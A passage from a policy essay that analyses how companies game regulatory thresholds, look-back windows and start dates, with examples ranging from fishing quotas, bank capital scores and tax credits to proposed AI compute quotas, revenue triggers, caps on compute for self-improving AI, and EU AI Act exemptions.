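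The formal repeal came only in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a new rule removes most of the old one. The new rule also requires a licence for chips going to data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, to companies based in China and other embargoed countries. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by dividing its chips between linked buildings. The law firm advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together.

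### Choices in an AI compute quota

If a government limited the total compute used for AI training each year and allocated it first come, first served, developers would race to use it, as the halibut boats raced to catch fish. A lab that paused to fix its security would find less compute left when it returned, just as a skipper who stayed in port during a storm found less of the quota left. Giving each developer its own allowance would remove that pressure.

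It would also give existing developers a valuable asset. If they could sell it, the richest labs might buy most of the allowances. AI training is already more concentrated than halibut fishing ever was. Alaska limited how far owners could combine small holdings and let only original recipients and experienced crew buy quota. The EU kept 11% of its HFC quota for companies without a record in the baseline years. A cap on each company's share of compute, like the one proposed in California, would limit concentration more directly.

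A government would also have to decide what happens to unused allowances. Suppose each developer may use 12 units of compute a year, and one needs only 9. If the other 3 expire in December, the developer has reason to use them on something it can keep, such as synthetic data for next year's model. If unused units never expire, a developer that uses 3 units a year for three years can use 39 in the fourth, more than three times the yearly limit. That might be acceptable if the government cares about total computation over many years, but not if it is worried about the largest single model. Alaska's halibut quota holders can carry over up to 10% of their yearly allowance. Under the same rule, a developer could use at most 13.2 units in the second year.

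Carry-over limits do not prevent stockpiling before the quota begins. A developer cannot save computing time for later, but it can train models and generate data before the start date. Counting the compute already used to train a model when the developer resumes training it would address some of this stockpiling.

The baseline may be the most expensive choice to get wrong. Let b be the yearly allowance a developer earns for each chip-hour it used in the baseline period, n the number of years the quota lasts, v the value of permission to use one chip-hour, and c the cost of running a chip for an hour. Ignoring interest, running chips on useless work during the baseline period pays if

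b × n × v > c.

If b is 0.8, the quota lasts five years and a chip-hour costs $2, wasting a chip-hour to raise the baseline is profitable whenever permission to use one is worth more than 50 cents. Using a baseline period that ended before anyone proposed the quota removes this incentive, because developers can no longer change their figures. But if the government later recalculates the baseline from recent use, as the EU did every three years for HFCs, developers again have reason to use all of their allowance.

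An old baseline goes out of date quickly in AI. If a developer's compute grows fourfold a year, its use two years ago was a sixteenth of its use today. The government could set the total quota from current use and use the older figures only to divide it among developers, though this would still favour established labs over ones that had grown quickly since.

A baseline can also penalise restraint, as it did for Mulder. A lab that delayed training for safety reasons during the baseline period would get a smaller allowance than one that kept training. Alaska reduced this problem by letting each halibut boat owner count their best five of the seven years from 1984 to 1990. If a compute quota counted a developer's best six quarters out of eight, a pause like OpenAI's in August 2026 need not reduce its allowance.

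## Revenue, users and compute shares measured over a period

A government usually sets a quota's baseline once but checks a flow trigger every month or year. Each check gives companies near the threshold another chance to look smaller than they usually are. What they can gain depends on the look-back window, the past period over which the regulator adds up or averages the figure.

### How deep a dip has to be

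Suppose an online service has a steady 48 million users a month, and heavier duties apply from 45 million. If the regulator counts users on one day of the year, the service only needs to lose slightly more than 3 million of them for that day. If the regulator averages over w months, a temporary dip works only when

d × m > (x − k) × w,

where x is the usual level, k the threshold, d the depth of the dip and m its length in months. A one-month dip would have to exceed 18 million users under a six-month average and 36 million under a twelve-month average. Few services would turn away three-quarters of their users for a month to avoid a compliance bill.

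If revenue is measured by calendar year, a company can stay exempt for another year by postponing a few sales from December to January. Under a rolling twelve-month total checked every month, the same delay would extend the exemption by only about a month.

Averages over long windows lag behind growth. If a service adds 5 million users every month, its six-month average is 12.5 million below its latest monthly figure. A legislature that lengthens the window to reduce the effect of dips also leaves fast-growing companies outside the rule for longer, which is a bigger problem in AI than in banking.

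### Large banks on the last day of the year

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, scores the world's largest banks on how much damage their failure would do. The score combines measures such as a bank's size, its links to other banks and its business abroad, each as a share of the total for all the large banks. A bank with 130 points or more must hold extra capital, starting at 1% of its risk-weighted assets (its loans and investments, adjusted for risk). The requirement usually rises by half a percentage point for each further 100 points. Under the original method, most of the figures came from the last day of the bank's financial year.

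A bank with 335 points and €500 billion of risk-weighted assets would face a requirement of 2% of those assets, or €10 billion. At 325 points, the requirement would be 1.5%, or €7.5 billion. The bank could lower its requirement by €2.5 billion for a year by reducing its score by 3% for one day.

Behn, Mangiante, Parisi and Wedow (2019) compared banks' activity at year-end with the rest of the year in a European Central Bank study, *Behind the Scenes of the Beauty Contest*. They found that systemically important banks cut back a range of activities at year-end, which lowered their capital requirements. The effect was stronger among banks with more reason to reduce their systemic-importance scores and among those whose balance sheets were easier to adjust.

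A fall in December would prove little by itself, because markets are quiet then and some countries tax banks on their year-end balance sheets. The banks with the most to gain from a lower score shrink most, which is better evidence because a quiet market does not explain it. Economists at the Federal Reserve found similar behaviour in the United States, where the largest banks mainly reduced their derivatives in the fourth quarter.

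These dips also affect other companies, because some banking services are harder to get at the end of December. They can also make a bank that doesn't shrink rank as riskier than one that does.

In March 2024 the Basel Committee proposed using averages over the year for most of the figures. The bank in the example could still get from 335 points to 325, but if it shrank for only two weeks, it would have to shed about 260 points, more than three-quarters of its score. The Federal Reserve had proposed averages for American banks in 2023, along with steps of a tenth of a percentage point instead of half a point. On €500 billion of assets, each step would be worth €0.5 billion instead of €2.5 billion, so a bank would have to shrink much more during a brief dip and would gain less from it.

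### French companies with 49 employees

Many French labour laws start to apply when a company has 50 employees. The company then has to set up a works council with its own budget, share profits with its staff and draw up a formal plan before making ten or more people redundant.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied the effect in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, using records of all French firms from 1995 to 2007. The number of firms normally falls smoothly as size increases, but France had more firms than expected just below 50 employees and fewer from 50 upwards. To estimate the cost of the laws, they built a model in which better managers run larger firms, then calculated how expensive the duties would have to be for the observed number of firms to stop growing at 49.

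The study estimated that the rules cost as much as a 2.3% tax on labour. It put the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, given how slowly French wages fall, or 1.3% if wages could adjust freely. Workers bore most of the loss, while small firms gained because larger firms hired less and labour became cheaper.

The GDP figures depend heavily on the model, but the cluster is visible in the raw counts. Some of it may come from firms that understated their staff numbers without hiring fewer people, much as the Pakistani companies adjusted their reported costs. Two French government statisticians, Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier, reported in 2010 that the gap at 50 employees was much smaller in social security records than in tax files.

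At the time, a company had to have a works council once it had employed at least 50 people for a total of twelve months in the previous three years. It could not avoid the duty by letting two people go in December; it had to stay small for years. Banks, by contrast, shrank for a few days and then resumed their business. A long window prevents that kind of temporary dip, but if the duties are expensive enough, it can give companies a permanent reason not to grow.

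A 2019 French law made many of the thresholds apply only after a company has been at or above them for five calendar years in a row. A single year below restarts the count. This gives a growing company time to prepare, but also a strong incentive to have an occasional low year. With a threshold of 50 employees, a company that averages 51 could drop to 49 every fifth year and never become subject to the duties. If the threshold applied to a five-year average instead, the company would be subject to them throughout.

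### Revenue and users in technology law

The windows in three technology laws differ in length and in how a company leaves the rule.

| Law | What counts | Look-back window | How the duties end |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Over $500 million of gross revenue, affiliates included | Previous calendar year | One calendar year at or below the threshold |
| EU Digital Services Act | At least 45 million average monthly users in the EU | Six months | A full year below the threshold |
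| EU Digital Markets Act | At least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU, plus a test of company size | Each of the last three financial years, for the user figures | A review by the European Commission |

Under California's SB 53 test, a developer's revenue includes that of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls or that have the same owner. A small lab inside a large corporation is therefore a large developer from its first frontier model. If the corporation holds only a minority stake without control, the lab has to reach $500 million on its own. The first version of the test set the threshold at $100 million. Raising it was one of the changes that addressed opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

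AI companies may find it harder than carmakers to move revenue between years. Accounting rules spread a subscription's revenue over the months it covers. A $12 million annual contract that starts on 1 December adds only $1 million to that year's revenue, so postponing it to January removes only $1 million. Revenue from pay-as-you-go customers counts when they use the service, so a developer could reduce it in December only by cutting prices or limiting use. These methods could probably keep a company heading for $505 million below a $500 million threshold, but not one heading for $600 million.

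The Digital Services Act puts its heaviest duties on very large online platforms and search engines, which have to assess the risks they create and pay for yearly audits. Every platform has to publish its average monthly user count at least every six months. A platform that averages 45 million or more can expect the Commission to designate it, and the duties start four months after designation. To leave, it has to stay below the threshold for an uninterrupted year. Leaving is therefore slower than entering, and a single low half-year doesn't release a designated platform from its duties. In 2025 the Commission released Stripchat, an adult site whose user numbers had stayed below the threshold.

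When a service is growing quickly, its average number of users over a period can be well below current use. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's search feature had an average of 41.3 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to the end of March 2025, and 120.4 million over the six months to the end of September. The first average was under the threshold, but given that growth, the number for March alone was probably over it.

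A company can also dispute who counts as a user. Zalando, an online fashion shop, sells its own stock alongside products from other sellers, and only the marketplace for other sellers is a platform under the Act. Zalando estimated that the platform had about 30 million users, based on the other sellers' share of its sales. The Commission counted all of the roughly 83 million visitors, because Zalando could not show which of them had seen only its own products. The EU's General Court sided with the Commission in September 2025. The two counts differed by more than 50 million users, far more than Zalando could have removed by timing a temporary drop in users.

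The Digital Markets Act covers "gatekeepers", companies that businesses depend on to reach their customers. A service must meet the Act's user thresholds in each of three consecutive years. A service with 50, 44 and 60 million users averages more than 51 million but fails because of the middle year. A new service that reached 100 million users in its first year would not pass until the end of its third. The Commission can still designate a company that falls short, after a market investigation, so a company cannot rely on one deliberately bad year to avoid designation.

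That power matters more for AI than the exact length of the window. Three years may be a reasonable time to confirm that a shop or social network has a lasting hold on its market, but a leading AI company can release several generations of models in that time.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) proposes basing the trigger on a company's yearly research spending. Ball has since joined OpenAI, according to Ziosi, and OpenAI would be one of the first companies subject to such a rule.

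Their case rests partly on the weaknesses of compute thresholds. Training compute has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do, as developers get more capability from having models reason during use and learn from other models. A company test would cover a lab regardless of how much compute went into each model, so the lab would not avoid coverage by splitting its work among several smaller models.

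Many of the risks also come from how a company behaves, whatever the size of any one model. A lab can fail to protect its model weights from theft, or give an unreleased system too much access to the lab's computers. A company-wide duty can apply continuously and cover security, internal use and the treatment of staff who report problems.

The approach also spares small companies. David Sacks wrote in October 2026 that some ideas in Anthropic's draft bill could be reasonable if limited to "true frontier companies", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A high spending threshold would directly meet that condition.

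Spending is easier to manipulate than revenue, because managers set the research budget in advance. If duties costing $40 million a year began at $1 billion of spending, a lab planning to spend $1.02 billion might cut $20 million of research to avoid them. The leading labs spend too much for this to work, but labs in the next tier could do it. A lab could also have a partner pay for its computing, unless the law counted the value of what the lab received as well as what it paid.

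The main objection to a spending threshold is that a small company can build a dangerous model, and a company below the threshold would have no duties however dangerous its model was. At the prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, and adapting a capable model that anyone can download costs far less.

Supporters can reply that new abilities usually appear first at the companies that spend the most, so legislators would learn of them from those companies' reports before smaller companies catch up. How much time legislators would have depends on how fast training gets cheaper. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that costs $140 million today could be matched for $17.5 million in three years. By then the legislature may know about the danger, but the company test would still exempt the smaller developer unless lawmakers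 had changed it.

This is a good argument for keeping a light model-based duty alongside heavier duties for large companies, as SB 53 does. A government could also learn about small developers from the companies that rent them chips. CSIS notes that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have put obligations on compute providers and auditors, whereas SB 53 and New York's act apply only to developers.

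Using several company tests closes other gaps. The *California AI Worker Protection Act* (2026), a proposed ballot initiative, includes measures of AI research spending, AI revenue, valuation, capital raised and staff, so a lab with no sales could still be identified by the capital it had raised. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the Assure Act, a California bill, would extend the state's existing rules to more companies and more of the development process.

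### A cap on the share of compute

Newsom's November 2026 recommendations included a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation.

California state senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act on 7 December, with the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, as sponsors. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill would cap the share of compute that leading labs devote to self-improvement. Labs would also have to wait before using a new model to help train others. The California Office of Emergency Services would reconsider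 the cap and the waiting period every quarter. Labs would publish monthly reports on how much compute goes to safety and how much to making models more capable, and independent evaluators would verify the reports.

Accounts of the bill differ on when the limits would start. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Move to Curb Self-Improving AI with New Oversight Bills* (2026) reports that the emergency office could impose them only after certain findings, for instance that AI was advancing fast enough to threaten security or developers' control. If so, the trigger would be an official judgment about the pace of AI, which a lab could not avoid just by managing its own figures. The office could also require labs to devote a minimum percentage of their compute to reducing risks.

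Let R be the compute a lab uses for self-improvement, T its total compute and q the cap. The lab complies if

R / T ≤ q.

It can therefore comply by reducing R or by increasing T. The table assumes a cap of 20%, a figure chosen only for illustration.

| The lab's response | Self-improvement | Other work | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30 | 70 | 100 | 30% |
| Moves 10 units to other work | 20 | 80 | 100 | 20% |
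| Adds 50 units of other work | 30 | 120 | 150 | 20% |
| Complies, then doubles in size | 40 | 160 | 200 | 20% |

In the third row, the lab does as much self-improvement as before, and in the last row it does a third more, while complying with the cap throughout. A share cap limits only the fraction of compute a lab spends on self-improvement, so the amount can grow as fast as the lab's total compute.

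If self-improvement is capped at a share q of a lab's compute, each additional unit of it requires 1/q − 1 units of other work, or four units at a cap of 20%. If a chip-hour costs $2 and the other work is useless, the lab must spend an extra $8 for each additional chip-hour of self-improvement. If the other work is serving paying customers, the lab pays nothing extra. The cap would therefore restrict labs that only do research more than labs with very popular products. A research lab could loosen its own limit by merging with a company that runs a large AI service, or by offering free use to millions of people.

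The state could prevent some of this by counting only research and training in T, not customer use, although a lab could still raise T with a large conventional training run. An absolute limit on R would remove the problem of the denominator, but the state would have to choose a number for each lab, with all the difficulties of dividing a quota. The law would also have to measure T in operations. If it counted chip-hours, a lab could raise T with cheap old chips, each counted the same as a new one.

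A minimum share for safety work creates the opposite incentive. A lab with 8 units of safety work out of 100 can reach 10% by adding 2 more and cutting 2 units of something else, or by moving 20 units of other work to a separate company. Counting affiliates together would stop the second method, as it does in SB 53's revenue test. But it would also make T larger, which can weaken the cap on self-improvement.

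When a rule caps a dangerous activity, a long look-back window makes the figure harder to manipulate but permits intense bursts. With a 20% cap measured over a quarter, a lab of constant size could spend 60% of its compute on self-improvement in January and none in February or March. A month may be enough for the rapid progress that the bill is meant to slow. The state could set two caps, such as 20% over a quarter and 25% in any week. The weekly cap would limit bursts, and the quarterly cap would prevent a lab from running at 25% all the time.

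The compulsory wait would hold back fast labs more than slow ones. With a 30-day wait, a lab that needs 90 days to build each generation of models could complete about three a year instead of four. If AI shortened the work to 10 days, the lab could complete about nine instead of 36. But the law would have to define when the wait begins. If it began when a model was finished, a lab could declare an early version finished and keep improving it during the wait. Restarting the wait after any substantial further training would prevent that.

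Quarterly adjustment limits how long a lab can benefit from good timing, since a limit that is too loose lasts only three months. But it also gives labs a reason to look slow just before each review, for example by holding back an impressive result until the following week. Verified monthly reports make this harder if the emergency office gives all three months equal weight. If it relied mainly on the latest figures, labs could time their results around the review, as banks could around 31 December.

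Becker said the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, but didn't name them. If the law ranked labs this way, each lab's status would depend on its rivals, so a lab in sixth place couldn't calculate exactly how much faster it could go before the limits applied. That would make it harder to stop just short of the threshold. But the fifth-placed lab could escape the limits by slowing slightly, and they would then apply to a competitor that hadn't changed what it was doing.

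*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a draft of the SAFE AI Act would leave the measure open, letting a federal AI agency require labs to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources that go into development. The agency could choose an absolute limit on compute, which a lab could not meet by enlarging its other work. However, most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, so labs could use that time to do the work that the limits might later restrict. Neither this draft nor the revised FRONTIER Act would override stronger state laws, so California's cap could apply during that time if the legislature passed it.

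## Rules that begin or end on a fixed date

A company cannot postpone a calendar date, so under a date trigger it can only choose how much to do beforehand. That choice depends on what the law requires it to have done by that date. To keep a tax credit, for example, a wind farm might already have to be generating power, or it might only have to be under construction. A company that has to finish less before the date can keep more of its later business under the old rule.

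### The American wind credit

The American production tax credit pays the owner of a wind farm for each unit of electricity the farm generates in its first ten years. Congress created the credit in 1992 with an end date and renewed it many times. Until 2013, a wind farm had to be running by the end date to qualify.

The US Energy Information Administration's *Wind energy tax credit set to expire at the end of 2012* (2012) reports that Congress let the credit expire three times between 1999 and 2004, and each time renewed it retroactively some months later. Developers rushed to finish wind farms in the year before each expiry and built far fewer in the year after. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Production Tax Credit for Renewable Energy* reports that installations fell by between 76 and 93% after the credit expired.

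One of the steepest drops in wind construction followed the shortest lapse in the federal tax credit, which lasted two days according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *2016 Wind Technologies Market Report* (2017). Evwind's *U.S. Wind Energy Construction Booms After 92 Percent Drop in 2013* (2014) reports that new turbines fell from 13,131 megawatts in 2012 to 1,084 in 2013. Developers had spent a year finishing whatever they could, so they had little ready to build next when Congress renewed the credit on 2 January 2013. The renewal also removed the hurry to finish, because a project now only had to start construction by the end of 2013 to qualify. That December, developers had more than 12,000 megawatts under construction.

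Developers added an average of 7.1 gigawatts a year over 2012 and 2013, the same as the average for the decade to 2016. This suggests that the deadline mostly moved construction from one year to another, though the comparison is rough because the decade includes both years. The credit also doesn't explain every dip. EIA attributes the 2010 slowdown to the recession, weaker demand for new power plants and cheap natural gas.

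### Locking in a credit with 5% of the cost

From 2013, a developer could show that it had started construction either by doing physical work or by spending 5% of the project's total cost. It could buy a few turbines, store them and build most of the wind farm later. At first it had two years to finish without having to prove continuous work, and in 2016 the tax authority extended this to four.

Suppose a developer planned a 200-megawatt wind farm in 2016. At that year's average price of $1,590 per kilowatt, the project would cost $318 million, and 5% of that is about $16 million. If the turbines produced 40% of their maximum output on average, the owner would receive about $16.8 million a year in credits at the 2017 rate, or $168 million over ten years. Congress had cut the credits by a fifth for projects started in 2017. Spending the $16 million in December 2016 instead of January 2017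 would therefore be worth about $34 million. Even if the equipment sat in a warehouse for three years, the interest at 10% would be only about $5 million.

Developers bought large amounts of equipment. Estimates collected by the U.S. Department of Energy put the capacity that had qualified by the end of 2016 at 30 to 70 gigawatts, when the country's wind farms totalled 82. One company, NextEra Energy, said it had qualified more than 10 gigawatts. Wood Mackenzie's *More than 61GW of US wind turbine equipment has qualified* (2019) gives a later count of over 55 gigawatts for 2016 and 2017 together. At 7.1 gigawatts a year, building that much would take almost eight years, about twice as long as the rule allowed. Developers must have been planning a boom, or buying more than they expected to use because holding a place cost so little.

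The deadline for finishing then caused a second rush. EIA's *Tax credit phaseout encourages more wind power plants to be added* (May 2019) forecast that 44.7% of that year's new wind capacity would start running in December. Wood Mackenzie reported that developers were paying extra for transport and construction as the end of 2020 approached.

A law of July 2025 gave wind and solar developers until 4 July 2026 to secure their tax credits by starting construction. Within days, an executive order directed the Treasury to prevent the "artificial acceleration or manipulation of eligibility" (quoted in Holland & Knight's *Beginning of Construction for Solar and Wind Facilities*). On 15 August the tax authority abolished the 5% test for all wind projects and all but the smallest solar ones, leaving only the physical work test (The Tax Adviser's *IRS generally eliminates 5% safe harbor for determining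 beginning of construction*). This measure against rushing created a short new deadline, because it applied to projects starting from 2 September and developers still had about two weeks to use the old test (Mondaq's *IRS Issues New Begin Construction Rules for Solar and Wind Projects*, 2025).

By then many developers had already acted. St. John (2026), in *Solar and wind try to navigate Trump’s obstacle course for tax credits*, reports Wood Mackenzie's forecast that 216 to 240 gigawatts of solar projects would qualify by the deadline. Of these, 61% had qualified before the law passed. One executive who follows the tax credit market had seen a surge since mid-2024, as large developers anticipated the change. Later applicants had to meet the physical test by ordering custom equipment such as large transformers, which smaller developers found harder to afford. A federal judge struck down the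 abolition of the 5% test in June 2026, too late to help most of them.

An AI law that exempted any model already in training would have a similar weakness. For a planned run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations, the first 5% is 10²⁵ operations, which costs about $14 million at the prices assumed earlier. A developer could complete that 5% before the start date, save the partly trained model and finish it later under the exemption. It would gain less than a wind developer, because a turbine is still useful after three years in a warehouse, while a three-year-old model design is probably obsolete.

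### The last months of the electric-car credit

The electric-car credit, which no longer had a sales cap, also ended on a fixed date. In July 2025 Congress moved that date from 2032 to 30 September 2025, giving buyers less than three months' notice. Buyers with a binding contract by that day could take delivery later and still get the credit, according to Alabama Public Radio's *EV sales surge in the U.S* (2025).

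Cox Automotive's *Q2 2025 EV Sales* (2025) reports 607,089 sales of new electric cars in the United States in the first half of the year, or about 303,500 a quarter. Sales then rose to a record 438,487 in July to September (Cox Automotive, 2025). October sales were 74,835, down 48.9% from September, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *U.S. EV sales sink after federal incentive ends* (2025). Some October buyers may still have received the federal credit through an earlier contract, in which case unsubsidised sales fell even further.

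The table's figures for the later quarters come from EVXL's *The 2025 EV Sales Numbers Are In* (2026), CollisionWeek's *EV Sales Decline Moderates in Q1 as Market Share Holds Near 6%* (2026) and Cox Automotive's *EV Sales in the U.S. Continue to Rise* (2026). The third column compares each quarter with the average for the first half of 2025, and the last column adds up the differences.

| Quarter | US electric-car sales | Difference from 303,500 | Running difference |
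|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | 438,487 | +135,000 | +135,000 |
| October to December 2025 | 234,171 | −69,000 | +66,000 |
| January to March 2026 | 216,399 | −87,000 | −22,000 |
| April to June 2026 | about 247,500 | −56,000 | −78,000 |
| July to September 2026 | 262,649 | −41,000 | −118,000 |

The later shortfall exceeded the surplus of 135,000 early in 2026, and sales were still 13% below their earlier level that autumn. If buyers had only moved their purchases forward, sales would have returned to that level once the shortfall matched the surplus. On this baseline, a little over half of the 253,000 missing sales had moved forward and the rest were lost.

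The share of the missing sales that had moved forward depends on the baseline, because electric-car sales were higher in the second half of 2024 than in the first half of 2025. If each quarter is instead compared with the same quarter a year earlier, with summer 2024 as the baseline for both summers, the surplus is about 100,000 and the shortfall about 350,000. Less than a third of the missing sales would then have moved forward. Neither calculation isolates the credit's effect, because carmakers were also cancelling planned electric models. If a subsidy persuades people to buy electric cars, sales should fall when it ends, whatever date the government chooses, so the loss isn't necessarily a fault in the deadline.

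Results varied in other countries. JD Power (2025) reports that the electric share of Canadian car sales rose to 16.8% before a pause in subsidies, fell to 6.8% by February 2025 and recovered only to 8.0% by July. In Britain, the share dropped to 9.9% in the month after a subsidy ended in 2022 but doubled by 2025, helped by a rule requiring carmakers to sell more electric cars. In France, the share continued to rise.

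Tesla's own total is a poor measure of the rush because it covers worldwide deliveries. *Tesla investors look past a record quarter of vehicle deliveries* (Carlson, 2025) reports that the company delivered a record 497,099 cars in the third quarter. Cox Automotive puts Tesla's share of American electric-car sales at 41%, or about 180,000 cars, so most of its deliveries were in countries where the credit didn't apply. Figures in The Standard (2026) imply that Tesla's worldwide deliveries fell by 16% in the next quarter, to about 418,000, while the American electric-car market fell by 46%.

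Tesla changed its plans because of the EV credit's expiry date. It had started building a cheaper model in June 2025 but postponed the launch until the fourth quarter. S&P Global's *Tesla bets on cheaper models, autonomy to recover demand* (2025) quotes its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, saying Tesla would focus on delivering "as many vehicles as possible in the US before the EV credit expires". Taneja stated this motive on an earnings call, whereas in 2018 outsiders could only infer the company's motive from its inventory and shipments.

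### Memory chips before the export controls

American export controls on AI hardware ban new sales from a certain date but don't take back what buyers already have, so Chinese companies have good reason to buy early. The best-documented example is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked chips that feed data to an AI processor. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese firms stockpile high-end Samsung chips as they await new US curbs* (August 2024) reported that Huawei, Baidu and others had been stockpiling HBM from Samsung since early 2024. One source said China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of that year.

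The United States announced the controls on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimate that Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China during that month. They put China's total stock from all suppliers at 13 million, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors. At the same ratio, the December purchases would be enough for about 860,000 processors, more than the 805,000 Ascend chips of all kinds that they expected Huawei to ship in 2025.

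These are outside analysts' estimates, and the same article also describes Samsung's exports as spread over a quarter, so the exact figure for December is uncertain. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* also gives 7 million and values the total at more than $1 billion, but it may be relying on the same estimate. As a partial check, TrendForce reports that sources told CSIS that Huawei's stored HBM would last a full year. Growing demand for AI chips could explain a steady rise in purchases, but it is unlikely to explain a year's supply arriving in a few weeks.

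The stockpile postponed the shortage, much as European importers' refrigerant stocks had. Patel and colleagues expected Huawei to run short of foreign memory by the end of 2025, and CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker, to produce about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. At that rate, CXMT would need three and a half years to match the December purchases alone.

The analysts blame the long build-up of official and press signals as well as the month's notice. CXMT bought years' worth of manufacturing tools in 2024 because it expected the United States to blacklist it, which had still not happened by September 2025. Buyers also benefit when countries start their controls on different dates. Japan and the Netherlands often copy American controls on chipmaking tools about six months later, if at all, and Chinese firms use the gap to place rush orders with suppliers there.

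Giving less notice leaves companies less time to rush purchases through before a rule starts. In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia AI chips, about $1 billion for delivery that year and the rest for 2024. In October, the United States announced new controls with 30 days' notice, then told Nvidia within a week that they applied immediately. The 2024 deliveries were already due after the original start date, and the rule applied to exports, not orders, but the change prevented several weeks of last-minute shipments.

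### Older AI models and systems in Europe

The EU AI Act exempts general-purpose models released before 2 August 2025 until 2 August 2027. It exempts older high-risk systems, such as software for choosing job applicants, until their design changes significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

A developer with a model almost ready in July 2025 could gain up to two years of exemption by releasing it before August. For a model with a short commercial life, that could be most of its time on the market. But the developer's next model would not be exempt, so the developer would soon need the same documents and copyright policy. The Commission also couldn't fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, which reduced the benefit of the first year, so a company would be unlikely to release an unfinished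 model to get the exemption.

Release dates show no obvious rush to qualify for the exemption. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI released its gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August. Either company could probably have launched a few days earlier if it had valued the exemption highly. Some companies, including xAI with Grok 4, did release models in July, but AI companies release models in most months. Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of European releases around the date, and such a count would need to separate new models from updates to old ones.

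The high-risk exemption is worth more because it has no general end date. Suppose complying would cost a supplier of hiring software €1 million over the product's life. The supplier planned to launch in March 2028, but by spending an extra €300,000 it could launch before the duties begin and save €700,000 overall. It would then also have a reason not to redesign the product. A redesign that would bring in €800,000 of profit would not be worthwhile if it ended the exemption and so cost the supplier €1 million, even if it made the software fairer or safer.

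The supplier has more time to act before the high-risk duties start than the original Act allowed. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Without the amendment, the duties for uses such as hiring and credit scoring would have started six days after it took effect.

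The European Commission tied the exemption to the new dates in its proposal for the amendment, so products launched during the extra time would also qualify. It explained that once a provider had lawfully sold one unit, later units of the same design would share the exemption. This would be easier than qualifying by buying 5% of a wind farm, since a supplier could exempt a whole product line with a single early sale.

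The first date is a year away, so it is too early to look for a rush of high-risk systems, and one may be hard to detect later. Providers have to register many of these systems in a public EU database, but that duty starts when the others do, so there will be no complete list of what was on the market beforehand. A regulator checking a claim to the exemption would have to rely on contracts and version histories.

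### Whether the law should protect existing investments

In *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions* (1986), Louis Kaplow argues that governments should usually not compensate or exempt companies when a rule changes. A new law is a risk like a new competitor or a fall in demand, and nobody compensates companies for those. Investors can spread the risk by owning shares in many companies. Compensation and exemptions also weaken the incentive to prepare for new rules. For example, a supplier might be able to build a compliant system today for an extra €1 million, or convert a non-compliant one after the law takes effect for €3 million. A supplier that expects the law would build the compliant system now, unless it also expects an exemption, in which case it would build the cheaper system and never convert it.

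Steven Shavell's *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering* (2008) shows why an exemption can still be worthwhile. A company that has already made a lasting investment to meet the old standard may have to spend far more to meet a new one than a company starting from nothing. Suppose a new type of filter prevents €15 million more damage than the old type. A new factory can install it for an extra €5 million, so the law should require the new filter there. An existing factory would have to spend €30 million to replace a working filter, twice the benefit, so society is better off if it keeps the old one.

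Shavell's and Kaplow's arguments can both be correct, because Shavell's is strongest for companies that invested before anyone could foresee the rule, and Kaplow's for those that invested once it was foreseeable. If lawmakers accept both, the exemption should cover what existed when the rule became predictable, rather than when it took effect. The Dutch government did roughly this when it based phosphate rights on the number of cows each farm had on the day of the announcement.

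The AI Act's dates are much later. It came into force on 1 August 2024, but its exemption for general-purpose models covers everything released in the following year. Some of those models were already in training, and their developers could not easily reconstruct records of data gathered years before. The Commission's guidelines therefore don't require providers to retrain older models where that is impossible or to recover data records at disproportionate cost, a concession that Shavell's argument supports.

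It gives less support to a model whose training began in early 2025, when the date was already public. The model's developer did have one good excuse. The Commission published its guidelines and the accompanying code of practice only in July 2025, a few weeks before the duties began, and few companies could design a model around details that didn't exist yet. That excuse is weaker for a supplier that designs a hiring system in 2027.

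### When companies expect the date to move

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), Jacob Gersen defends such laws because a legislature that is unsure how a policy will work can try it and decide again with better information. Supporters then have to win a new vote to keep the law, instead of opponents having to win one to repeal it. Gersen's argument for temporary laws is attractive for AI rules because legislators write them with little evidence about systems that change every few months.

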